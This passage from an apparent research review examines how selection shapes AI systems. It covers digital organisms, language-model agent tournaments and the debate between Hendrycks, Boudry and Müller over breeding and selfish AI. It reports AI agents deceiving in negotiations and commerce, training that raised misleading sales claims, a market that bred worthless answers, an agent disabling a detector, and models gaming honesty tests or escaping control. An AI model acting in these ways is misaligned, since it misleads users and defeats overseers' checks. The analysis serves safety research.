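Ackley and Littman had also found that populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, but they published no statistical tests and few of their settings. In the new trials, evolution alone did worse than walking at random, probably because it had too little time to work. Learning can help a creature during its own life, but selection improves behaviour only from one generation to the next, and half of the evolution-only populations died out within about 750 steps.

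The results are weaker evidence that inherited goals help. Learning without inheritance extended survival by about 110 steps over fixed networks, and adding inheritance extended it by only about 60 more. Replacing the networks with short lists of rules raised survival to 1,277 steps, so the form of the controller mattered more than evolution did. Longer runs might give evolved goals more of an advantage.

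### Greedy and restrained foragers

In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (2023), Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier evolved neural networks in a world without rewards or resets. Up to 1,000 agents foraged on a grid of 80,000 cells for a million steps. An agent's energy fell by 0.025 each step and rose by 1 with each meal, to a maximum of 3. If its energy stayed above a threshold for 140 steps, it produced a child in the same cell, with slightly mutated weights. If its energy stayed too low for 200 steps, it died. No agent lived beyond 650 steps. The networks had a short memory, but their weights did not change during life.

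Food grew mostly next to existing food. In the most fertile part of the grid, an empty cell beside food was about 40 times as likely to grow food as an isolated one. Agents that ate all the food in a patch therefore destroyed most of its future supply.

Three of the five runs collapsed. In the run that the researchers studied most closely, food was plentiful at first, and fast-moving agents crossed the map eating greedily until most of it was bare. From about step 200,000, a more restrained kind of agent became common. It stayed beside a patch of food, left some uneaten and waited for it to spread. The two kinds then coexisted for the rest of the run.

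In another run, the agents destroyed almost every patch. Food then appeared only at scattered spots, where waiting brought little benefit, and restrained foragers were rare. Restraint seems to have depended on the survival of some patches that were worth leaving alone.

Hamon and colleagues then tested 50 agents from the end of the main run, each one alone, with different amounts of food. Nine were slower to eat when food was plentiful than when it was scarce. When the researchers let the agents reproduce during the test, so that new neighbours appeared, average consumption rose. The group later slowed down and began leaving food uneaten again.

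Food did not grow back in the solitary tests, so the nine agents gained nothing by leaving it, but they still held back from eating. This looks more like an inherited habit than a calculation about future supply, although the agents may not have had time to register the change.

The rule for reproduction probably made restraint easier. An agent could have at most four children in its life, however much it ate, and it could not store more than 3 units of energy. Children were also born beside their parents, so uneaten food often went to relatives. Hamon and colleagues suggest testing this last explanation in future experiments.

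An earlier experiment with small foraging robots did test the effect of relatedness, as Winfield (2024), in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, recounts. A robot could push a small object to the nest alone, but large objects needed several robots. Unrelated robots evolved to push the small ones, which was best for their own scores. Related robots evolved to push the large ones together, at a cost to themselves. The results matched Hamilton's rule, which predicts that altruism will spread when

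r × b > c

where r is how closely the two individuals are related, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the altruist. If r is 0.5, giving up 2 units of fitness to provide 6 is favoured, because 0.5 × 6 = 3. If r is 0.2, it is not, because 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. The robots had a foraging score, so relatedness can produce cooperation under either kind of selection.

Cooperation can also survive by accident. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms that evolved to release a substance that helped their neighbours. After researchers made releasing it a greater disadvantage to the organism, most populations quickly lost the genes responsible. A few kept them because those genes overlapped with genes the organisms needed to survive, so a mutation could rarely remove one without damaging the other.

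### Self-copying programs from random code

Tierra started with a program that could already copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) instead started with 131,072 random 64-byte strings, treated as programs. In each round, the system joined the programs in random pairs, ran the combined code and split it in two again. The code could overwrite itself, so both programs often changed.

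Self-copying programs took hold within 16,000 rounds in 40% of 1,000 runs. They could arise even without random mutations, because programs in the population kept rewriting one another. None have appeared so far in one other simple programming language.

The system never added or removed programs, so a program could reproduce only by overwriting its partner with a copy of itself. The partner served only as memory space for the copy.

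*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes a similar world with a task added. Programs that solved a mathematical problem interacted more often, but they still had to copy themselves. Over a million rounds, programs that could do both came to dominate. Self-copying programs overwrote the rest, even those that solved the problem well. The task did influence which of the self-copying programs won.

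### Core War

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which programs compete in a shared memory of typically 8,000 cells. A program wins by making its opponents crash, for instance by placing in memory an instruction that stops any process that runs it. Kumar and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to write and mutate these programs. In each round, they evolved a new program to do well against the winners of earlier rounds.

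The fitness formula rewards programs for surviving and for eliminating rivals. In a battle with N programs and T steps, the programs still running at each step split N/T points equally. With two programs and 100 steps, each step is worth 0.02 points in total. If both programs last to the end, each scores 1. If A crashes B after 25 steps, B scores 0.25 and A scores 0.25 + 75 × 0.02 = 1.75. This is breeder selection because people wrote the formula and controlled the copying, although the programs' world resembles Tierra.

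Programs that evolved against a single human-written opponent on average beat or drew with only 28% of human-written programs. Further rounds of evolution made them effective against more opponents. Separate runs drifted weakly towards similar behaviour, but not similar code. One evolved program beat 80% of the human-written ones.

The best programs generally ran many parallel threads but used little of the memory. A rival has to stop every thread to win, so extra threads help a program survive. They don't bring more processor time, since each program executes one instruction per turn. Using a lot of memory helped mainly when a program had few threads. These results are averages over many different opponents, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that selection rewarded being hard to kill more than occupying memory.

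### From the copying rule to gathering

In task-scored training, gathering spreads only if it happens to raise the score. In most of these digital worlds, by contrast, an organism without energy or memory leaves no copies. The covariance between gathering and offspring in the Price equation is therefore positive almost by construction, up to the amount that a copy needs. Beyond that amount, the value of taking more depends on the details of the world:

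| World | What a copy requires | What limits the gain from taking more |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Processor time and a block of memory | Larger programs take longer to copy |
| Creatures with evaluation networks | 60 units of energy | Energy cannot exceed 100 |
| Foragers without rewards | Enough energy for 140 steps | Energy cannot exceed 3, and children come no faster |
| Random code | Another program's space | Nothing, until copies fill the memory |
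| Core War | A high score for outlasting rivals | Memory held earns no points |

Hoarding was less common in these experiments than taking from others. Most of the organisms could not store much, but they could often reach a neighbour's code, food or processor. These cases fit Boudry's conditional version of the anthropomorphism objection well, since blind selection among programs quickly produced exploitation. They also support the point that selection need not produce selfishness, because restraint evolved where patches survived and cooperation evolved where neighbours were related.

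The organisms are far simpler than any modern AI system. Tierra's first program had 80 instructions, and each forager's network had 2,445 parameters. Neither could plan, so their behaviour is good evidence of what a copying rule rewards but not of what a capable agent would do. Instrumental convergence could lead a capable agent to gather resources without any such rule, but it might also foresee that overuse would ruin a shared food supply and agree on limits with its neighbours, which the foragers could not do.

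The results should carry over best to capable agents under a similar rule. Suppose agents paid for their own computing from their earnings and used any surplus to start copies of themselves. Earning more than they spent would then matter as much to them as food did to the foragers, whatever tasks they had been built for. If the number of copies were unlimited, the agents would also lack the caps that made restraint easier for the foragers.

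Ray thought that mutations would break ordinary computer code too often for it to evolve, so he designed Tierra's language to tolerate them better. This brittleness is less of an obstacle when language models write the mutations. In the Core War experiments, the model rewrote programs outside the battle, under the researchers' control. An agent that could call a language model could rewrite its own copies, although each generation would take far more computation than one of Tierra's.

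## Language-model agents selected for competitive success

Tierra's parasites and the greedy foragers could exploit their surroundings but, unlike language models, could not plan, bargain or lie. Since 2024, researchers have run small competitions among language-model agents. They copy the successful agents, or train a model on the winning messages, and then measure how the agents' behaviour has changed.

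### A giving game over ten generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a giving game for 12 rounds. Each agent starts with 10 units of a resource. In each round, the program pairs the agents, and one in each pair decides how many units to give up. The other receives twice that number. Agents take turns giving and never meet the same partner again, so no agent can repay a gift directly. A donor sees what share of its resources the recipient gave away in the previous round, what share the recipient's partner in that round gave in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds.

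Giving leaves the donor with fewer units but makes the group richer. The average agent would finish with 30,720 units if every donor gave everything, while each agent would finish with its original 10 if nobody gave anything.

Vallinder and Hughes had language-model agents play a game over ten generations, with five runs for each of three 2024 models. After each game, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents then received the survivors' strategies and scores, and each wrote its own strategy.

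Average resources rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed little with Gemini 1.5 Flash and fell with GPT-4o. One GPT-4o agent in the first generation planned to start by giving 20% of its resources, and one in the tenth planned to start with 6%. The corresponding figures for two Claude agents were 40% and 62%. Two of the five Claude runs failed. First-generation donations averaged 44% and 47% in those runs and between 50% and 54% in the others, so a group may need a minimum level of initial generosity, though five runs are too few to establish a threshold.

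In another version, donors could spend some of their units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude agents became even richer, although they punished in only 0.06% of encounters. The possibility of punishment may have mattered more than its use, but the runs varied a lot. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and ended up much poorer. GPT-4o's results barely changed.

Vallinder and Hughes could not tell how much of the change came from selection. In Claude's best run, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and in GPT-4o's, often less generous. This difference belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation and could have changed average generosity even if the program had picked survivors at random.

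### Tournaments among strategies

The prisoner's dilemma shows when taking from another player earns more than cooperating. In the usual version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Suppose a match ends after each round with probability p, and the opponent plays tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A player who always cooperates averages 3/p points per match. One who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average of 4 + 1/p. Cooperating is better when p is below one half. At p = 0.1, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14, while at p = 0.75, cooperating earns 4 and defecting earns 5.3.

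Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran evolutionary tournaments with these payoffs. Their main population had 24 players, two for each of ten hand-written strategies and two each for a Google and an OpenAI model. After every player had met every other, the number of copies of each strategy changed roughly as follows:

new number = old number × (average score per move / mean score of all strategies)²

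A strategy that scored 20% above the mean therefore grew by about 44%, before rounding.

With p = 0.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 85% of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 88%, and both survived all five phases. With p = 0.75, Gemini cooperated in 2% of its moves and grew from 2 copies to 16, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96% and died out. Each condition ran only once, but the results are consistent with the arithmetic.

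Neither model changed during the tournament. Gemini already tended to defect when matches were short, and selection made Gemini more common. The prompt told both models the value of p and asked them to maximise their scores. Gemini mostly stopped defecting when matches were long, so its defection looks more like a means to a higher score than a drive to defect.

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote complete strategies for 1,000-round matches, with instructions to be aggressive, cooperative or neutral. In populations of 12, high scorers gradually replaced others until only one attitude was left. If the three attitudes started in equal numbers, one with no advantage would take over in a third of runs. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies took over in only 13 to 19%, depending on the style of prompt. This rose to between 16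 and 28% when each move had a 10% chance of being accidentally reversed, possibly because deliberate defections were then harder to tell from accidental ones.

Cooperation did much worse in large anonymous groups. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three newer models write "selfish" and "collective" strategies for three games. In the public goods game, each player can contribute one unit, which the game doubles and divides equally among the group. In the collective risk game, everyone benefits if at least half contribute. In the third, players share a resource that regrows unless they take too much. Players see how many others cooperated, but not which ones.

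A simulated population of 512 users then chose among the models and attitudes, tending to imitate users who earned more. The table gives the average result after 2,000 generations. Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total for the group and 100% at the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
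| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

In the public goods game, a player who contributes one unit gets back half a unit in a group of 4 and about 0.03 in a group of 64. Small groups are also more likely to consist entirely of collective users, who then do very well and attract imitators. If half of all users are collective, this happens in about one in 16 groups of 4 but almost never in groups of 64. Grouping had a similar effect on the evolved altruistic rewards in the apple-picking games.

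People supplied both attitudes in advance, so these tournaments show which one spreads, but not whether selection would create selfishness in a population that lacked it.

### Training on an audience's choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained the models themselves. Two open models with 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social-media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them and made comments. One method trained the model on the message most of them preferred. The other also trained it to predict their comments. Both methods select among a model's behaviours, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, and involve no population of agents.

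El and Zou then compared each trained model with its original version on new items and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or misleading claims. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of contests against the original.

| Setting and model | Gain, choices only | Gain, choices and comments | Misleading before | Misleading, choices only | Misleading, choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
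| Sales, Qwen | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.3 | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.4 | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.2 | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4 | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8 | 2.4 | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric in the campaign statements rose from 27% to 30% with Qwen and from 23% to 24–25% with Llama. Posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour also became slightly more common with both models. This happened even though the prompts included instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, a detail absent from the product description.

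The effects look larger in the best-known figures from this work than in the table. The 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Qwen's misleading pitches increased by about half, or about five pitches in a thousand, while its sales hardly improved.

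El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. The models again became more persuasive, and misleading sales pitches and populism again increased. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The trained Llama model was also more persuasive to people, who preferred its product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The evidence for a modest rise in exaggeration is fairly good, and stronger than the evidence for a general rise in harmful content.

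### A market with an unselected control

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, addressed the problem that Vallinder and Hughes had left open. They gave 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 hard multiplication problems for 25 rounds. The copies differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. When an agent went bankrupt, it received a new prompt, which was a rewritten version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents.

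One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other ignored mistakes but charged one unit for each token, the small pieces of text in which a model writes. A third population had no money at all, and the program replaced two random agents each round. The results are averages over ten runs:

| Population | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
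|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points in the first market and fell by 27 in the second. Compared with the unselected population, it ended 27 points higher in the first market and 57 points lower in the second. The language model that rewrote the prompts seems to have been biased towards careful working even when nothing rewarded it, although the rise without selection was not statistically significant. The raw changes may therefore overstate the effect of selection in the first market and understate it in the second.

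Nobody told the agents about the payments or gave them feedback, so they could not have been scheming to get paid for bad work. An agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Prompts that called for silence lasted longer, but the model needs to write out its working to multiply large numbers correctly. Accuracy therefore fell because it was tied to length. Similarly, in Soubki and colleagues' experiment, the habit of following suggestions spread because it was linked to correct answers.

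The evolved prompts included "Silence is mandatory" and "You are a silent calculator". These instructions do not mention cost, so an agent would probably keep following them even if tokens were free. In that respect they resemble a drive more than Gemini's defection does. Although the agents took payment for useless answers, they gathered nothing beyond their fees, so the instructions have little to do with greed.

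### Behaviour that came before selection

Some experiments described in evolutionary terms mostly show how the models already behaved. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts, then rewrote their own instructions after seeing how a session had gone. Without any instruction about honesty, their win rates rose from between 2 and 10% to between 20 and 48%. The experiment had no population and only one round of rewriting, although the paper describes deception as evolutionarily stable, a term for a strategy that rivals cannot displace from a population. Agents said something false in 84 to 94% of sessions before the rewriting and 90 to 98% afterwards. The share of GPT-5's turns that were deceptive did rise more clearly, from 64% to 78%.

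Competition can bring out deception and other misconduct without anyone copying or retraining an agent. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails between agents that ran rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. The agents had instructions to make a profit but none for or against deception. False claims, manipulation, price-fixing or threats appeared in 12.6% of the emails. The odds of such an email were 1.65 times as high after the sender had received one, and 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock. If an experimenter bred agents in this setting and found a similar rate, that rate alone would not be evidence that selection had an effect.

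In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), agents reproduced without being told to when food was plentiful. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), attacks made up 9 to 14% of actions when agents had to compete to survive, but disappeared when every agent survived and competed only for mates. The researchers attribute the agents' behaviour to their training text, which they call a kind of "genetic memory".

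This complicates the anthropomorphism objection, because selection among such agents can start from selfishness or generosity that a model has already learned from human text.

### Conditions that favoured taking or giving

These experiments used different models and games, so the safest comparisons are those where one group of researchers changed a single condition. Three of them concern whether a player's conduct has consequences later. Defection spread when matches were likely to end soon. Selfish strategies did better in groups of 64 than in groups of 4. When Vallinder and Hughes let donors see only one round of history instead of three, cooperation grew less with Claude and stopped growing with Gemini. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) explores public gossip as a remedy for agents that never meet again, since it lets donors refuse those who have been stingy to others.

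What the judge can see also matters. El and Zou's simulated customers read the pitches but not the product descriptions, and the clients in the bidding experiment could not see the bidders' actual abilities. In both cases, an invented detail could win votes but not lose them. El and Zou suggest that real users, who can check facts elsewhere, might punish fabrication. In the market that charged for tokens, nobody penalised wrong answers, and the agents' accuracy collapsed.

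Agents that can gain at a rival's expense have an incentive to take, but they don't always do so. Vallinder and Hughes kept the richer half of the agents in each generation, so every gift of 5 units gave 10 to an agent competing with the donor for survival. Giving still spread in most of the Claude runs, because donors could favour recipients who had been generous. In an earlier experiment with the game Trust-and-Split, a language model likewise learned to exploit a fixed opponent but to cooperate with one that retaliated.

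All of these games are short and small. The giving game lasted ten generations and the arithmetic market 25 rounds, and neither let agents acquire anything useful outside the game, such as computing power or wider permissions. Most of the agents that played for points or money were instructed to maximise them, so keeping resources was part of their task and does not count as acquisitive behaviour. The prisoner's dilemma is so well known that models can draw on decades of published advice about it.

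## Whether human breeding of AI prevents selfish traits

People controlled the copying in most of the competitions among language-model agents, but some of those competitions still favoured defectors or worthless answers. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have argued about how well such control protects against selfish traits. Most of them accept that AI development can be a form of selection, but they disagree about whether it will turn out more like natural selection, which produced parasites, or more like dog breeding.

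### Hendrycks's argument

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will shape AI systems and tend to make them selfish. Boudry and Friederich (2024) answered in the journal article *The Selfish Machine*. In outline, Hendrycks's argument runs:

1. Many AI systems will exist, and they will differ from one another.
2. People will copy and imitate some of them more than others.
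3. New systems will resemble the earlier ones on which developers base them.
4. These are Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection will act on AI.
5. Natural selection usually favours selfishness. Altruism evolves only in special circumstances, for instance among relatives or between partners who can repay each other.
6. Those circumstances are unlikely to hold between people and AI systems far more capable than they are.
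7. So the most successful AI systems will tend to be selfish.

A system can be selfish in this sense without having a selfish motive, as a parasite is. Hendrycks expects selfish traits to come mainly from competition. He predicts that companies and governments will hand more decisions to AI agents because their rivals do, and will pick the agents that win, even if those agents deceive people or have weak moral constraints.

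The first four steps are sound, and population-based training already meets Lewontin's conditions on a small scale. Step 5 is weaker, because the conditions don't specify who or what decides which variants leave copies. Hendrycks set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection, arguing that it matters little to the theory. The philosopher Robert Brandon likewise called artificial selection "just one type of natural selection", in a remark quoted in *The causes of COVID-19*.

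Boudry and Friederich reply that the argument shifts between two senses of "natural selection". Step 4 needs only the broad sense, which includes dog breeding. Step 5 is true mainly of blind selection, in which nobody picks the winners. This criticism is fair, but Hendrycks could still be right if competition among companies rewarded selfish systems. Whether it would depends on what the companies and their customers want, which can't be inferred from Lewontin's conditions.

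### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich compare kinds of selection using a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. In a 2009 book, he placed evolving populations in a "Darwinian space", whose dimensions are features that a population can have to different degrees. Typical cases of natural selection lie close together in this space, and marginal cases lie further out. The first four rows of the table are among his dimensions, and Boudry and Friederich add the last two when they discuss AI. The right-hand column applies each dimension to AI methods.

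| Dimension | Typical natural selection | AI methods |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of copying | High, with occasional mutations | Exact for a network's weights, unless a program adds noise |
| Smoothness of the fitness landscape | Small changes mostly have small effects | Similar for weights, but a random change often breaks code |
| Dependence of success on an individual's own features | Strong | Strong, but noisy scores can favour a lucky learner |
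| Specialised reproductive parts | Separate egg and sperm cells | None, since the weights that act are also the ones that a program copies |
| Source of inheritance | Parents only | Often several lineages, as when developers merge models or borrow methods |
| Direction by intelligent agents | None | People set the test, and people or language models may design the changes |

Marginal cases are common outside AI too. Empires grow and shrink without any clear moment of birth. Most computer viruses spread at different rates but never mutate, so selection has no new variants to act on.

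Boudry and Friederich think direction by intelligent agents matters most. Designers can guide both which variants appear and which survive, and they consider the choice of survivors more important. They conclude that AI development is far from typical natural selection.

Selection among AI systems does seem to differ from typical natural selection, but the size of that difference is a poor measure of safety. In population-based training, for instance, systems inherit learned habits, which is unusual and would help an acquisitive habit spread. Borrowing between lineages makes family trees harder to draw, but it also lets a successful trick spread to systems that did not descend from the one where it first appeared.

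### Domesticated systems

Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. Boudry and Friederich note that house cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. Dogs are a clearer case, because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. The same three conditions that produced wolves thus also produced meek and obedient animals.

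Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is in the same position. Developers decide which systems to build on and release, and they have reasons to reject selfish or deceitful ones. GPT-5, for example, did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other language models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich discuss evolutionary algorithms in only a few sentences, and count them as domesticated because people still decide whether to launch, change or stop each system. By this standard, PBT, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine are all domesticated.

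A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Boudry and Friederich make this point, so they claim only that selection follows the breeders' wishes.

Competition between breeders might override those wishes. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation and nuclear power became safer even though their industries were competitive. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, and the costs of the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am. Regulators also knew which failures to look for. The comparison is more encouraging where customers can see the harm and suffer from it than where the harm is hidden or falls on others. In El and Zou's experiment, for example, simulated customers could not check a sales pitch against the product description. Boudry and Friederich grant that AI's range of uses and its opacity make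 it harder to regulate, but they see no reason why either would favour selfishness.

### The exchange in PNAS

The dispute moved to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, when Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warned in *Evolvable AI* that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge. Müller and Szathmáry are evolutionary biologists, and Steels is an AI researcher. All three think such systems could bring about a "major transition" in evolution. Only seven or eight of these have occurred in nearly 4 billion years, according to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026).

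The paper that introduced the names "breeder" and "ecosystem" for the two kinds of selection argues that selfish copying in an ecosystem reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Tierra's parasites are an example. A system doesn't have to be cleverer than its victims to manipulate them. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the paper from Szathmáry's institute, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the mammals it infects.

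Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeding will keep AI under control. Farmers selected animals for traits such as milk yield, which did not affect their ability to manage the animals, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive them or escape.

Boudry replied in a letter to the journal and made the case at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, which points out that chess programs have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. This is good evidence that skill doesn't by itself create a wish to escape. It doesn't answer the worry about the ability to escape, though, because a chess program has no information about its developers or the computer it runs on, whereas a coding agent selected for general problem-solving may have a good deal about both.

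Müller and colleagues also argued that nobody controls the copying of open models, which anyone can download and change. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners made their own choices and produced a great variety of crops and dogs, so many independent selectors should make it less likely that all AI becomes selfish. This argument works if the selectors want different things, as dog owners did when they wanted dogs for herding, guarding and company. But if most people who copy trading agents want profit, they will select for much the same traits.

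Boudry has the stronger argument about the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues described as a step towards an ecosystem. As Boudry says, people chose its benchmarks, and agents' scores on them largely determined which agents became parents.

### Failures and side effects that the test misses

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems "phenotypically", by their outward behaviour, and can therefore miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a system does something disastrous in one of every 100,000 situations. It has about a 90% chance of passing 10,000 random tests without a failure, and testers need about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If people use the system a million times a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

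In *What Does AI Want?*, written after the reply, Boudry concedes that the point is probably true and carries some risk, and adds that dog breeders also judged by outward traits for thousands of years without knowing about genes. But a badly bred dog can harm only a few people, while a flaw in an AI model is present in every copy.

Developers have some ways round the problem. Boudry and Friederich mention progress in tracing what happens inside neural networks, so developers need not rely only on outward behaviour. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) suggests using evolutionary searches that look for variety to generate unusual test situations. Such a search could find a rare failure with far fewer tests than random sampling. It will work less well if the system can recognise a test, as Ofria's digital organisms in effect did when they stopped copying themselves in response to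 the test's inputs.

A breeder's test can also spread traits it doesn't measure. Suppose agents that hoard computing time do slightly better at their tasks, giving hoarding and test scores a correlation of 0.3. Suppose also that both follow a bell curve. If a breeder copies the top-scoring fifth, their average score is about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, and their average hoarding is 0.3 × 1.4, or about 0.42, standard deviations above its own mean. If the copies inherit both traits, average hoarding rises by that much in one generation.

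The breeder can stop hoarding from spreading by measuring it and subtracting 0.3 points from the task score for each unit, with hoarding and task score both in standard deviations. This reduces the covariance between hoarding and the score from 0.3 to 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. The correction works only for hoarding that the breeder can measure, so any hidden form that helps with the task will continue to spread.

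Boudry and Friederich's own examples include a harmful side effect of this general kind, in which breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accidentally reactivating a dormant gene. Natural selection has side effects too, such as the human liking for sweetness. If Anyone Builds It's *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* adds the desire for hot meals and notes that people with such drives later invented birth control.

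Wang and colleagues' apple-picking games and Pilgrim and colleagues' market are more direct evidence. The games mostly bred selfish rewards when scores were individual and groups were random, and the market's charge for tokens bred useless answers. Both groups of researchers kept control of reproduction, but the tests they chose favoured traits that a customer would not have wanted. Changing the tests reversed both outcomes, which supports Boudry's view that a breeder can correct such mistakes if somebody notices them.

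### Whether deception presupposes selfishness

A capable AI system might work out how people select systems and hide any trait they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection threatens to be circular. An agent has a reason to protect its selfish traits from selection only if it is already somewhat selfish, so its deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. They add that a truly Darwinian explanation requires deception and selfishness to increase over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against them.

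The charge of circularity applies to how selfishness begins, but not to how it spreads. An antibiotic spreads resistance by killing the rivals of the few bacteria that are already resistant. Tests that remove openly selfish systems could favour hidden selfishness in the same way, if something else first supplied a little of it. Human text could be a source, and so could reinforcement learning, which can strengthen motives that developers did not choose.

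Deceptive behaviour can also evolve without any motive, as it did in Ofria's organisms. But those organisms copied themselves, so this was not pure breeding. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent that disabled a detector is a closer example of breeding, because people controlled all the copying. The behaviour appeared after only two changes in the agent's ancestry, far fewer than the many generations that Boudry and Friederich require.

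In the later essay, Boudry argues that language models don't really deceive anyone. He thinks they are only continuing a story in the way their training text suggests. A moth's misleading wing pattern benefits the genes behind it, which spread when predators are fooled. A language model has no such "locus of interest", because once it is in use, its future copies don't depend on whether its false statements fool anyone.

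That explanation is plausible for many tests, especially those with scenarios that resemble fiction. But it is hard to reconcile with another of Boudry's arguments. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry says that deceptive behaviour lowers a model's fitness because companies retrain the model and select against the behaviour in later releases. If so, a model's future does depend partly on whether people detect its deception, and undetected deception has a selective advantage.

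How much this matters depends on how good the detection is. Boudry cites improving scores on alignment tests as a sign that domestication is working. These scores are some evidence of that, but they would also improve if models had only learned what the tests reward, as the late version of o3 might have done on a test of honesty.

### Drexler's claim about whole systems

Boudry's view that models have no interests of their own draws on the engineer Eric Drexler. In *The Resource Frame*, which he substantially revised in January 2026, Drexler says that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures—not whole systems facing survival pressures".

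An animal has to stay alive to pass on its genes, so survival underlies all its other abilities. A neural network has no such need, and its training objective doesn't include the network's persistence. Drexler also contrasts an animal that dies without offspring, which contributes nothing further, with gradient descent, which uses information from poor intermediate versions of a network to find better ones.

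Population-based training doesn't fit the first part of this claim. The program compares complete trained networks and overwrites all the weights of the losers, so what they learned is lost, as it is when an animal dies. Drexler's contrast fits evolution strategies better, because even a low-scoring copy affects the next update. A network's weights are parameters, so Drexler could still call selection among networks selection on parameters, but this would remove his contrast with whole systems, because the weights contain nearly everything the network has learned.

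Drexler's view of what selection rewards is better supported. In population-based training, as in evolution strategies, a network's tendency to preserve itself would spread only if it raised the score. Pilgrim and colleagues' market came closer to selecting for survival, because agents that ran out of money lost their prompts.

Such cases don't refute Drexler's claim, which is about what happens by default. He allows that reinforcement learning, imitation of human text and some designs can produce systems that pursue goals or protect themselves. He calls this "contingent agency" and argues that developers can deal with it by changing the conditions that cause it. His claim therefore describes how most developers work now, and is no guarantee of what they would get if they selected agents for staying in business.

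Drexler also compares AI to domestic animals, but he finds the comparison less comforting than Boudry does. Breeding for usefulness and appeal could produce systems that are extremely good at giving people what they seem to want while weakening people's judgement and independence. Social media algorithms selected for engagement have already done some of this. In such cases, people are harmed even though the breeder stays in control and gets the trait they selected for.

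### Copying outside human control

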